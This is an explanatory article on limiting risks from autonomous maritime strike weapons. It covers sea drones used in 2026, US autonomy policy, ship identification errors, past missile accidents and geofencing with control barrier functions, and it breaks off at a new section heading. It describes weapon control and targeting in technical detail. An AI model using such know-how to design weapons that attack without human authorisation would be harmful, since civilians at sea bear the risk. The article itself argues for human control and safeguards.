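# Operational risk mitigation for autonomous maritime strike systems

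## What these weapons are and how a mission can go wrong

Autonomous maritime strike systems are uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles and guided weapons that carry out part or all of an attack at sea without continuous human control. Navies want them because they put no crew in danger and cost far less than a warship. But an armed boat with nobody aboard can hit the wrong ship, or miss everything and keep going, with no sailor there to correct it. Operational risk mitigation means the measures that prevent such failures in a single mission, from rules about who may approve a target to mechanisms inside the warhead.

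The term "autonomous" is applied loosely to these weapons. Many of them depend on an operator, the person authorised to command the system during the mission, for the most important decisions. In some well-known cases, nobody outside the programme knows how much the software did.

### The main forms

The simplest form is the one-way attack vessel, an uncrewed boat that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. It is a type of uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a boat with no one aboard that is controlled remotely, by its own software, or by each in turn. News reports usually call USVs sea drones. One example is the Corsair, a 24-foot boat from the Texas company Saronic. Saronic says it has a payload of up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg), a range of 1,000 nautical miles and a speed above 35 knots, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack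 Iran* (2026). Ukraine's explosive boats had already forced Russia, which has a much larger navy, to move significant parts of its fleet away from occupied Crimea, according to The Aviationist (2026).

Other USVs launch missiles and are meant to return. Ukraine has put adapted air-to-air missiles on some of its boats, and American companies are planning larger vessels. Saildrone (2026) plans to fit a containerised missile launcher to its 52-metre Spectre. The US Navy intends to buy 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels from three companies (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, 2026). On a missile-launching USV, either the boat or the missile can go wrong independently.

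Armed uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) are harder to supervise than surface boats because they are usually out of radio contact when deep. Navies publish little about how they control UUVs, so most of the evidence on safeguards comes from surface boats.

The last group is missiles and torpedoes that find their own targets. Each has a seeker, a sensor with software that picks out a target and steers the weapon towards it. Sometimes a person has chosen the target before launch and the seeker only has to follow it. Other weapons go to an area, search it and attack whatever matches a stored description. An operator steers some torpedoes through a wire that unwinds behind them, and the torpedo's own sonar takes over near the end of the run.

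### Who is in control, and when

Under remote control, a person steers the boat and fires its weapon over a communication link. Under supervised autonomy, software steers and may start an action itself, while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, software finds a target and attacks it with no further human input.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. As the Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version appeared in 2012, the department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept this definition. The definition doesn't cover steering, so a boat that sails itself for two days and then waits for a person to approve the attack falls outside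 it, even though the boat is autonomous in the ordinary sense. A boat that is able to pick its own targets falls inside the definition even on a day when someone steers it by hand. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are classed separately as "semi-autonomous", and this category usually includes ordinary homing missiles. Just Security warned that people routinely mix up these categories, and that the confusion could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

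The official boundaries may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters described an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. In the revision, military planners said that humans initiate actions in current practice, and anticipated systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

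A single weapon can switch between several of these arrangements. When Saronic demonstrated the Corsair at a trade show in 2025, the boat first followed preset waypoints, Cushman reported in *Navy League 2025* (2025). In a second simulated mission, the user drew a polygon on the screen and the boat searched inside it. The user could also take manual control of the infrared camera and switch between two satellite links. United24 Media described a suspected Iranian tactic in which a crew takes the boat into the target area, transfers to another vessel and leaves the boat to continue the attack by remote control.

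The useful question is therefore who controls a given function at a given moment. Supervision also lasts only as long as the communications link. When the link drops, a supervised boat either continues unsupervised or does what its programmers prepared for that case, regardless of the mode shown on the operator's screen.

### Two uses in the summer of 2026

On 12 July 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, sent three Corsair sea drones into Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas, which overlooks the Strait of Hormuz. American forces had never used sea drones in combat. The official account, CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), is a 24-second video with a three-sentence caption. The video, filmed from an aircraft, shows the boats closing on a dock from different angles, as Naval News' *CENTCOM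 Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) noted. A midget submarine stands on a maintenance gantry at the pier. The clip ends right after the explosions, too early to judge the damage.

CENTCOM did not say in its caption how the boats were controlled. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) says they approached "under autonomous control", but cites only CENTCOM. It also credits the attack to the Navy's Task Force 59, whereas a US defence official told USNI News, according to The Aviationist, that CENTCOM ran the operation directly. The article is therefore weak evidence that the boats were autonomous. Sandboxx (2026) describes the Corsair in general terms as a boat that can run by itself, in a swarm or under remote control, with a person using a two-way data link to make decisions such as whether to use munitions. It is unknown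 whether the July boats worked this way. Saronic called them a "military variant" without giving further details.

Part of the video comes from a camera on one of the boats during its last run towards the pier. That boat blew up, so it must have sent the footage before then, which means at least one boat had a working outbound link close to the target. Somebody could have been watching, but the footage doesn't show that anyone was steering the boat or could have called it off.

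The strike was also fairly easy, because a dock does not move and planners can choose it days ahead. The attack took place in daylight, and The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* infers from this that the base had become a permissive environment for surface operations. Three hits on a pier are little evidence of how the same boats would perform against a moving ship, in traffic, with someone jamming them.

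More is public about the second case. During RIMPAC 2026, a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii, an uncrewed Saildrone Surveyor launched two JAGM missiles, and the companies announced it on 20 August. The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Completes Missile Launch Test Aboard its Sail-Powered Surveyor* (2026) reports that another craft supplied the data on the target, a stand-in for a fast attack craft. The launch went through ARES, a Navy fire-control system that Saildrone and Lockheed Martin (2026) both describe as remotely operated. Navy Leaders (2026) reported that the order to fire came from the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group. People away from the boat therefore made the decision to fire.

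Lockheed Martin lists a dual-mode seeker that can guide the missile after launch by homing on laser light reflected off the target or by using the missile's own radar. Someone has to keep the laser on the target in the first mode, but the missile can complete the attack on its own using radar. Neither company disclosed which mode the test used, how the boat was sailing at the time, or whether the missiles hit. The weapon was fired remotely and had some automated functions, so the test isn't evidence about full autonomy.

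### One attack boat, from tasking to aftermath

A mission to sink a particular warship with a one-way attack vessel begins with tasking, when staff choose the target, the route, the area where the boat may attack and the time its permission to attack expires. If they use old intelligence or mistype a coordinate, the boat can attack the wrong object even if every later step works correctly. The safeguards at this stage are target limits, a second person who checks the mission data, and a geofence, which is a stored boundary that the boat must not cross or outside which it must not attack.

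At launch, the boat's own handlers are in the most danger, because a fault in the warhead or the steering could kill them. The links, sensors and mission file should be checked first. Arming, the series of steps that makes the warhead able to explode, should not be complete until the boat is well clear.

Transit is the long phase of a mission, when mundane failures happen, such as a flooded engine, a collision with a fishing boat or a lost communications link. Enemy jamming can block satellite navigation such as GPS, and spoofing, which feeds the receiver false signals, can give the boat a wrong position without any sign of error. Collision avoidance and the geofence operate at this stage, along with lost-link behaviour, the actions programmed for a loss of contact. The boat may also have a safety monitor, a simple independent controller that overrides the main software when the boat is about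 to break a safety limit. Accidents in US tests in 2025 showed why the monitor's independence from the main software matters.

Then the boat has to find its target, and the main danger becomes mistaken identity. The warship may have left and a ferry may have taken its place. According to gCaptain, the Corsair has radar, cameras and software that track surrounding traffic and hazards. These help it avoid collisions, but detecting a ship is much easier than knowing whose it is. The safeguards are therefore strict identification rules and, where the link allows, an operator who confirms the target.

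On its final approach, a boat travelling at 35 knots covers the last nautical mile in about 103 seconds. In that time, the operator may have to notice through a wet camera that a tug is crossing the boat's path, decide what to do, and get a message through. The safeguard at this stage is an abort, an order or automatic decision to stop the attack. A recall, an order to break off the mission and return or go somewhere safe, is more useful earlier, when the boat still has sea room.

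The aftermath of a failed strike gets less attention than it deserves. If the boat misses or the warhead fails, a live explosive is left afloat. Armed sea drones went astray in the Black Sea in 2025 and 2026. A warhead may destroy itself after a set time, make itself unable to explode, or stop working when its battery runs down, but people still have to look for the wreck and warn shipping.

These measures are less independent than they look. Recall and remote abort both need the communications link, and the geofence usually needs satellite navigation, so one capable jammer can disable all three at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes any estimate that treats each safeguard as an independent chance to catch the error unreliable.

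### What the sea adds

Warships, tankers, ferries and fishing boats share the same water, and most of them are not involved in any conflict. gCaptain's *Tanker Ablaze Off UAE as More Attacks Rattle Gulf Shipping* (2026) reported that commercial tankers were coming under attack in July 2026 in the same region as the Bandar Abbas strike. A weapon crossing such waters passes many objects it must not hit before it reaches its permitted target.

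Communication at sea is poor for physical reasons. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Q&A with Vib Altekar, Co-Founder and CTO of Saronic Technologies*, Altekar explained that salt water on an antenna always degrades the signal and that the sea absorbs much of the power a boat transmits. Antenna height also limits range, because the radio waves that carry video travel roughly in straight lines. A standard approximation for the maximum range in kilometres is 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With one antenna 2 metres up on a small boat and another 25 metres up on a ship, the range is about 26 km. At 35 knots the boat is out of range in under 25 minutes, after which it needs a satellite or a relay aircraft. Radio hardly works underwater, so a UUV has to use sound. Altekar's solution is to keep boats on the surface that convert radio messages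 into acoustic ones, but this adds another point of failure.

According to Altekar, a typical mission could also last more than 30 days, even for a smaller boat, compared with 20 to 45 minutes for a small aerial drone. Over those weeks, waves slam the hull, marine life grows on it and birds sit on the equipment, so a sensor that worked at launch may no longer work on the day of the attack.

A boat drifts when its engine stops. A ground robot with a fault can usually halt and wait for someone to fetch it, but a boat with its engine off in a one-knot current moves 24 nautical miles in a day, perhaps out of the permitted area and into a shipping lane, with its warhead still aboard. After a fault, a system enters a safe state, the condition in which its designers expect it to do the least harm. Switching off, the most natural choice, is a poor safe state for an armed boat unless something has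 also made the warhead harmless.

### Risk belongs to the mission

In safety engineering, risk is the severity of a possible harm combined with its probability. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it this way. The 2012 directive likewise aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, so a weapon with a sound hull and a good warhead can still carry out an unintended engagement.

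The risk of an accident also depends on where the boat goes and what it is doing there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mission in 100 ends with the operator losing a boat whose warhead is still live. The chance that the stray boat strikes another vessel before the warhead goes dead might be 1 in 1,000 in an empty stretch of ocean and 1 in 10 in a busy strait. That would mean one accident per 100,000 missions in the ocean and one per 1,000 in the strait. By March 2026, Saronic could build about 1,000 Corsairs a year, according to Sandboxx. If each went on one such mission, the same boats would cause about one accident a century in the ocean or one a year in the strait.

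Severity also depends on location. The same 1,000 pounds of explosive might kill two people on a fishing skiff or hundreds on a ferry, and on a tanker it could start a fire and pollute a coast. People on land near a port are also at risk. In their report on the targeting doctrine, the Bloomberg reporters mentioned a Pentagon investigation into a strike that hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base at Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. They did not name the weapon, but anyone planning to send an explosive boat into a naval base also needs to know what is next to the base.

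On 8 June 2026, a Corsair picked up the crew of a crashed Army helicopter off Oman. Five weeks later, three Corsairs blew up at a pier in Bandar Abbas. A safety certificate for the Corsair as a boat would have covered both missions without describing the risk of either.

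## Choosing the target and avoiding the wrong vessel

The best time to prevent a mistaken attack is before launch, when the staff have charts, intelligence reports and time to disagree. They record their decisions in the mission file as limits that the boat's software can check at sea.

The tightest limit is a single target, such as one particular corvette at a known berth. The person giving the order can check beforehand where the ship is, what lies next to it and whether it is a lawful target. A looser order covers a class, such as any corvette of one design. The software then has to identify which ships belong to that class, and the person giving the order is approving attacks on ships that nobody has examined yet.

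Sightings also go stale. An hour after a sighting, a warship that makes 15 knots can be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After six hours the circle covers about 25,000 square nautical miles and may also contain ferries and fishing boats. The commander therefore sets a time window, so that permission to attack expires before the sighting is too old to rely on. The commander also sets a permitted area, which a geofence enforces.

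A one-way attack vessel is automatically limited to one attack because it destroys itself. Limiting the number of attacks is harder for a USV that may carry several missiles, and harder still for a group of boats. If five boats with no link between them are sent to attack one ship, the first may sink it and leave four armed boats searching for a vessel that matches the target description.

Finally, the order can list events that send the decision back to a person: the target is not where the plan put it, another vessel lies close alongside, two sensors disagree, or the satellite position jumps. Each event has to be something the boat can measure, because software can't use an instruction such as "ask if the situation changes" that relies on an officer's judgment.

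### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules on such limits are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The most important rule requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. A boat that has lost its communications link can't receive that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

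Unintended engagements include hitting the wrong ship and causing collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A boat that sinks the right corvette may therefore still cause an unintended engagement if it also sinks the ferry beside it. The department wants the probability and consequences of such events reduced to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds.

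How much scrutiny a weapon gets also depends on whether it is directed at a named target or a class of targets. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies as such a group, but a general class or a particular model of ship does not. A boat designed to attack any corvette of one design within a set area is therefore an autonomous weapon, regardless of the size of the area.

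An attack boat that selects its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that its target selection accounts for risks to non-targets. A substantial change in its intended targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Defense Department exempts some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, but no exemption covers this kind of boat. The deputy secretary can still waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

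The term "specific target group" is ambiguous once the group disperses. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may now seek out and attack them one at a time. The problem is worse at sea, because a flotilla that disperses may end up among merchant ships. A cautious commander would require a new human decision if the target group disperses.

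The current text is weaker than the old one on lost communications. The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from responding to a lost link by selecting and attacking targets that no authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind and treats a degraded link only as one cause of failure among many. A semi-autonomous weapon is still limited by definition to its operator's selections, with or without a link, but no clause requires an approved autonomous weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact with its operators.

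All of this may change. President Trump ordered an update in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by 3 September 2026, but there is no public sign of a revised text. Annual reviews are supposed to follow. Trump wants faster adoption of military AI, but he also requires systems to be "controllable", which he defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action.

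A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS argues for treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for sea drones because a boat can be classed as semi-autonomous even when software ashore proposes the target and a tired operator just clicks "accept".

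### Orders that software can check

A commander can choose the right limits and still write an unclear order. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on this problem for decades. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method for writing mission orders that both an officer and a computer can read. Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, funded the project.

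The method first divides the mission into phases, each with a goal and three possible results: success, failure or exception. For example, if the vehicle deploys successfully, it moves to the next phase. If deployment fails, it goes to a recovery phase, and an exception sends it to a holding phase to wait for instructions. Planners can draw the whole mission as a flow chart in which every result leads to a defined next step.

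*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives a short unarmed example. An underwater vehicle searches area A. If the search fails, it goes straight to area B. If the search succeeds, it first takes environmental samples in area A, and if the sampling fails, it goes directly to its recovery position. After searching area B, it makes a rendezvous in area C whatever it found, then heads for its recovery position.

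The planners then translate the order into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations allowed between them. The rules look like this:

Mission ⊑ =1 startsWith.Goal

Every mission must start with exactly one goal and include at least one goal. Only constraints can constrain a mission, and only a vehicle can perform it. A reasoning program applies these rules and looks for contradictions. If a planner merges two old files and leaves two different starting goals in the result, a person might overlook the mistake, but the program will report it every time. Planners then simulate the orders that pass and repeat the process until the mission runs properly.

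Two of the seven mission rules that Brutzman lists can't be written in this logic. One is that a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint on the mission. The other is that the vehicle must be able to achieve every goal. Checking either rule means comparing the mission's requirements with the vehicle's capabilities, so another program or a person has to do it.

Unfortunately, these rules matter most for avoiding the wrong ship. The order "do not attack hospital ships" is consistent even if nothing on board can recognise a hospital ship. A separate program could check whether the vehicle's entry includes "can identify hospital ships", but a person typed that entry, and only trials at sea can show whether it is true.

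Brutzman and colleagues conclude that humans can keep control over long distances and in deceptive conditions if orders are well defined and data is secure. Their case rests mainly on logical checks and simulated scenarios. These are good evidence that software can find certain mistakes in an order, but much weaker evidence that a weapon will correctly interpret what its sensors detect. Part of the method is useful even without software. Brutzman considers a mission clear if an officer can read it and say that their own crew could carry it out. If the officer can't, the order probably needs rewriting.

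### Working out what a ship is

Once the boat reaches its search area, radar usually makes the first contact. An echo gives distance and bearing, and after a few sweeps the software can work out course and speed. Identifying the vessel is harder, because a corvette and a small cargo ship of the same length can return similar echoes. A wooden fishing boat may disappear among reflections from the waves.

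A camera adds information about a ship's shape, but fairly late in the approach. If the camera is 1,920 pixels wide with a 30-degree field of view, a 100-metre ship seen side-on from 10 km covers about 37 pixels, enough to show that something is there. At 2 km it covers about 180 pixels, but by then a boat doing 35 knots is less than two minutes from impact. A zoom lens gives more detail but narrows the view and increases shake. If the ship is pointing towards the camera, most of its outline is hidden.

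Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night and can show where a ship's funnel and engines are. Heavy rain and fog weaken the image, and a ship with cold engines may not look much like the stored picture of it under way.

Underwater microphones pick up the sound of a ship's machinery and propellers. For example, a four-bladed propeller turning 120 times a minute produces a beat at 8 hertz, which software can compare with recordings of known ships. A submerged UUV may have few other ways to identify a ship. But merchant ships and naval auxiliaries sometimes use similar engines, and any ship sounds different when it changes speed.

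The software can also use signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on cargo ships above 300 gross tons that make international voyages. Warships are exempt, and many small fishing boats don't carry it. A captain may also switch it off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, as it might for a tanker in waters where tankers are under attack. In 2024, researchers led by Global Fishing Watch reported in *Nature* that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. A rule that treats ships that aren't broadcasting as hostile would therefore endanger many fishermen.

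AIS data can also be false. The messages don't include proof of who sent them, and crews enter some details by hand. In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. A crew can also broadcast a false position unknowingly if someone is spoofing the ship's satellite navigation.

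The last step is to compare radar contacts with known civilian traffic. Software matches each radar echo to an AIS track and checks whether the ship's apparent size, speed and route fit its reported identity. A vessel that left a commercial port this morning and has followed the ferry route is probably a ferry. It makes sense to use this evidence mainly as a reason *not* to attack. A warship posing as a merchant ship might then escape, but sinking a ferry would be a much worse mistake.

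If the evidence still conflicts, the boat should break off or ask a person. The software therefore needs "unknown" as a possible answer, because a program that can only choose between "corvette" and "ferry" will label a drilling rig as one or the other.

More sensors don't automatically defeat deception. In the hardest scenario that Brutzman and colleagues devised, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's signals. If a robot swarm reacts at once, it attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the safer version of the mission, a person has to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. This is a designed scenario, not a field trial, but it shows why a strong match on one signature shouldn't be enough to justify an attack.

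Published tests of ship recognition offer limited reassurance. SeaShips, a widely used set of 31,455 images that Chinese researchers released in 2018, covers six civilian types, including container ships, fishing boats and passenger ships. The best detector in the original tests had a mean average precision above 90%, a score that rewards finding the ships and penalises false detections. Later detectors have done better on the same images, but these come from fixed cameras on shore, and the set has no category for warships. A SeaShips score therefore doesn't measure how likely a wet camera on a pitching boat is to identify a frigate correctly in fog. Navies and manufacturers don't generally publish that figure, so claims of reliable recognition in bad weather are hard to check.

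### Why most flagged ships can be innocent

Even a very good score can mislead, because valid targets are usually rare. Suppose one vessel in 200 is a valid target, and a classifier detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 10,000 vessels there are 50 targets and 9,950 others. The classifier flags 47.5 of the targets on average, and 99.5 of the others. Only about 32% of the flagged vessels are valid:

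P(valid | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.32

A boat ordered to attack whatever the classifier flags would therefore hit the wrong ship about two times in three. Bad weather could make this much worse. If detection fell to 80% and false alarms rose to 3% (both invented figures), only about 12% of flagged vessels would be valid targets. Longer searches also raise the risk of a false alarm. If a boat passes 100 innocent vessels and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

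A second check removes most of the wrongly flagged vessels if its errors are independent of the first check's. When another sensor with the same accuracy checks the flagged vessels, about 45 targets and one innocent vessel remain flagged, so 98% of those are valid targets. However, the two checks together miss nearly 10% of the targets.

Real sensors tend to fail together. The fog that blurs an ordinary camera also weakens an infrared one, and a coastguard ship built on a naval hull looks wrong to both. The gain depends on how often a ship that the first sensor wrongly flagged gets past the second as well:

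| Share of first-check false alarms that also pass the second check | Share of remaining vessels that are valid targets |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 48% |

The table assumes that the second sensor recognises 95% of the real targets that reach it. Running the same camera's next 50 frames through the same program is hardly a second check, because whatever caused the first mistake is probably still in the picture.

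The commander's limits on where the system may attack can reduce targeting errors as much as an extra sensor. Suppose the commander uses intelligence to confine the attack to a naval anchorage where one vessel in five is a valid target. When the original classifier identifies a vessel there as a target, it is right about 96% of the time, even without a second check. That figure holds only if the intelligence is right about which vessels are in the anchorage.

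### Two missiles that hit civilian ships

In December 1988 an F/A-18 from the American aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile during an exercise off Kauai, Hawaii. The missile's radar seeker locked on to the Jag Vivek, an Indian-owned freighter about 76 metres long that had strayed into the area, instead of the intended target on the range. The Harpoon carried a dummy warhead, but the impact killed a sailor. The authorities had issued a warning to shipping, but the freighter had left port before receiving it.

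A semi-autonomous weapon can still choose the wrong ship, as a Harpoon did off Kauai. The Department of Defense counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous when tactics maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the operator's selected targets in its search area. Off Kauai, that meant keeping every other ship out of the area. The warning to shipping failed to do this, and the seeker could not distinguish a freighter from a practice target.

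The second accident happened on 1 July 2016, when a petty officer on the Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang accidentally launched a live Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile. The petty officer was practising launch procedures in harbour at Zuoying without proper supervision, and the fire-control system was in combat mode instead of training mode. The missile flew roughly 75 km towards the Penghu islands and hit a fishing boat, the Hsiang Li Sheng. It went through the boat without exploding, but killed the captain and injured three of his crew.

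In one incident, a radar-guided missile found a target even though no officer had approved one. Target limits offer no protection if a weapon can search and attack without a valid mission order. The safer default is for the weapon to be unable to attack when its order is missing or has expired.

Both missiles relied on radar seekers. A modern camera and classifier might well have distinguished a freighter or a fishing boat from the intended target, so the two accidents are weak evidence about how often newer systems would make the same mistake. But a seeker designed to find a ship will still tend to find one, and the people who launched it may be wrong about which other vessels are in the area.

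### Should a machine identify the target?

People also make fatal identification errors. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing. Stress doesn't affect software, which can compare a silhouette with thousands of stored ships faster than an operator can zoom in. Software also works without a communications link, when the alternative may be to attack the last known position without checking what is there.

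Military planners also argue, in the revised US targeting doctrine that NDTV described, that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". They warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but don't supply them. The need for speed is a weaker reason to automate attacks on ships than to automate missile defense. A corvette at 15 knots travels only 2.5 nautical miles in ten minutes, so an attacking boat often has time to circle and take another look.

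The main argument against machine identification is that it is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that use. But he was referring to large general-purpose models, and the service found no public indication that the Pentagon was using one inside an autonomous weapon. A ship classifier is a much narrower program, and its makers need to provide error rates for it.

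An attack on a correctly identified ship may still be unlawful. A warship may be surrendering or picking up survivors, and a captured ferry may be carrying troops or its original passengers. Brutzman accepts that machine learning can help classify ships if people apply it carefully, but considers it unsuitable for following the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. That seems right, so a person has to judge whether the ship may be attacked.

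Monitoring after deployment is another weak point. A classifier's accuracy can decline when an enemy repaints its ships or sails them in unfamiliar groups, and without monitoring, nobody would know if the false-alarm rate had risen from 1% to 5%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

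The best-supported use of machine identification is as a veto, where software can cancel an attack but never approve one. When such software makes a mistake, the usual result is that a warship survives. Letting software approve attacks on a whole class of ships in mixed traffic requires far better evidence than anyone has published.

An operator asked to confirm a target is likely to repeat the classifier's mistake if they see only the blurred picture from the boat, already labelled "corvette". A useful check requires information the classifier didn't have, such as a view from an aircraft or details from a phone call to the port.

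## Geofencing: keeping the weapon inside a permitted area

After launch, when nobody may be able to reach the boat, a geofence enforces the limits of the area the commander chose. The boat's memory holds the boundary as a list of coordinates, and software acts when the boat gets too close to that boundary. The software depends on an accurate position, but satellite navigation is often wrong or missing in several of the seas where navies might use these weapons.

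### Fences on movement and fences on attack

A movement fence limits where the boat may go, while an attack fence, usually much smaller, limits where its weapon may take effect. A boat might have permission to cross 200 nautical miles of open sea but to attack only inside one anchorage. It should be unable to attack anywhere else along the route, regardless of its classifier's output.

A one-way attack vessel carries its warhead to the target, so the software can compare the boat's path with both fences. A missile-launching USV is harder to contain because it can sit well inside its fence and hit a ship outside it. The software then has to check where the missile could end up, and the missile's seeker needs its own search limit.

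Exclusion zones are areas the boat must stay out of even when they lie within the permitted area. Planners draw them around ports, oil platforms and neutral waters. Territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from a country's coast, and Romania has proposed a rule for sea drones that uses the same distance.

Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, a paper on geofencing for cars, distinguish passive fences, which only warn someone, from active fences, which brake or steer. A passive fence is of little use on a boat that has lost its communications link. Yu and Scheidegger also note that a fence for an underwater vehicle is a volume, with depth limits as well as sides.

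### How the software enforces the line

The software repeats a calculation several times a second, starting by estimating the boat's position and the likely error in that estimate. A boat estimated to be 300 metres inside the permitted area can carry on if the likely error is 10 metres, but may already be outside if it is 2,000 metres.

Next, the software predicts the boat's path over the following seconds from its speed, heading, rate of turn and the current pushing it sideways, and compares that path with the boundary. Checking only the present position would be too late, because a boat at 35 knots needs room to turn. For a polygonal fence, the usual measure is the distance to the nearest edge, positive inside and negative outside. To find out which side the boat is on, the software draws an imaginary line outwards from the boat and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the boat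 is inside.

If the predicted margin is large enough, the software doesn't change the boat's commands. If not, it makes the smallest course change that keeps the boat inside, or cuts the engine if no turn can do so. It disables the attack if the predicted point of impact falls outside the attack fence.

Disabling the attack is the most dependable of these actions because it doesn't require the boat to manoeuvre. Stopping is the least satisfactory because the boat may still drift across the line.

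### Control barrier functions

Engineers often write the rule for approaching a boundary as a control barrier function, a formula that allows a vehicle to close in on the line only slowly when it is near. The basic condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h is the safe margin in metres, which is the distance to the boundary minus the possible position error. It is positive inside the safe area and zero at its edge. Time t is in seconds, and dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, in metres per second. This rate is negative while the boat approaches the boundary. The designers choose α, a positive constant in units of "per second" that sets what fraction of the remaining margin the boat may use up each second.

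If α = 0.1 and the boat is travelling at 18 metres per second (35 knots), the condition has no effect at a margin of 500 metres, where it allows an approach at 50 metres per second. It starts to limit the boat at 180 metres. At 90 metres the boat may approach the line at only 9 metres per second, so it must halve its speed, turn 60 degrees away from a head-on course, or combine smaller changes in both. If the boat satisfies the condition continuously, its margin after t seconds is at least its starting margin multiplied by e^(−αt), a lower bound that shrinks but never reaches zero.

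The formula filters the main software's commands before they reach the controls, and can override them. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions*, which covers uncrewed boats, the condition rules out certain combinations of rudder and thrust. The filter in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) shows that the method can run on a fast, real vehicle. In its flight test, an F-16 pilot deliberately flew towards a geofence. The filter took more control as the distance shrank, and about 25 seconds into the test its commands began to differ significantly from the pilot's. It had to coordinate a turn within hard limits on how fast the aircraft could roll and how tightly it could pull.

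The mathematical guarantee holds only if the boat always has a command available that satisfies the condition. With α = 1, the boat in the example would start to react only 18 metres from the line, far too late if it needs 60 metres to turn. The constant has to suit the boat's slowest response, including its response under a heavy load, in a following sea or with a damaged rudder.

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, that barrier functions ignore how likely and how serious an accident would be. They treat a breach into empty ocean the same as a breach into a harbour. The paper's planner gives each point on a ship's route a risk score and rejects any leg where the score exceeds a limit, even briefly. It has been demonstrated only in a simulated harbour entry. The two methods combine reasonably well, since the planner chooses a route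 far from the dangerous edges and the barrier function enforces the boundary.

### What the car study measured

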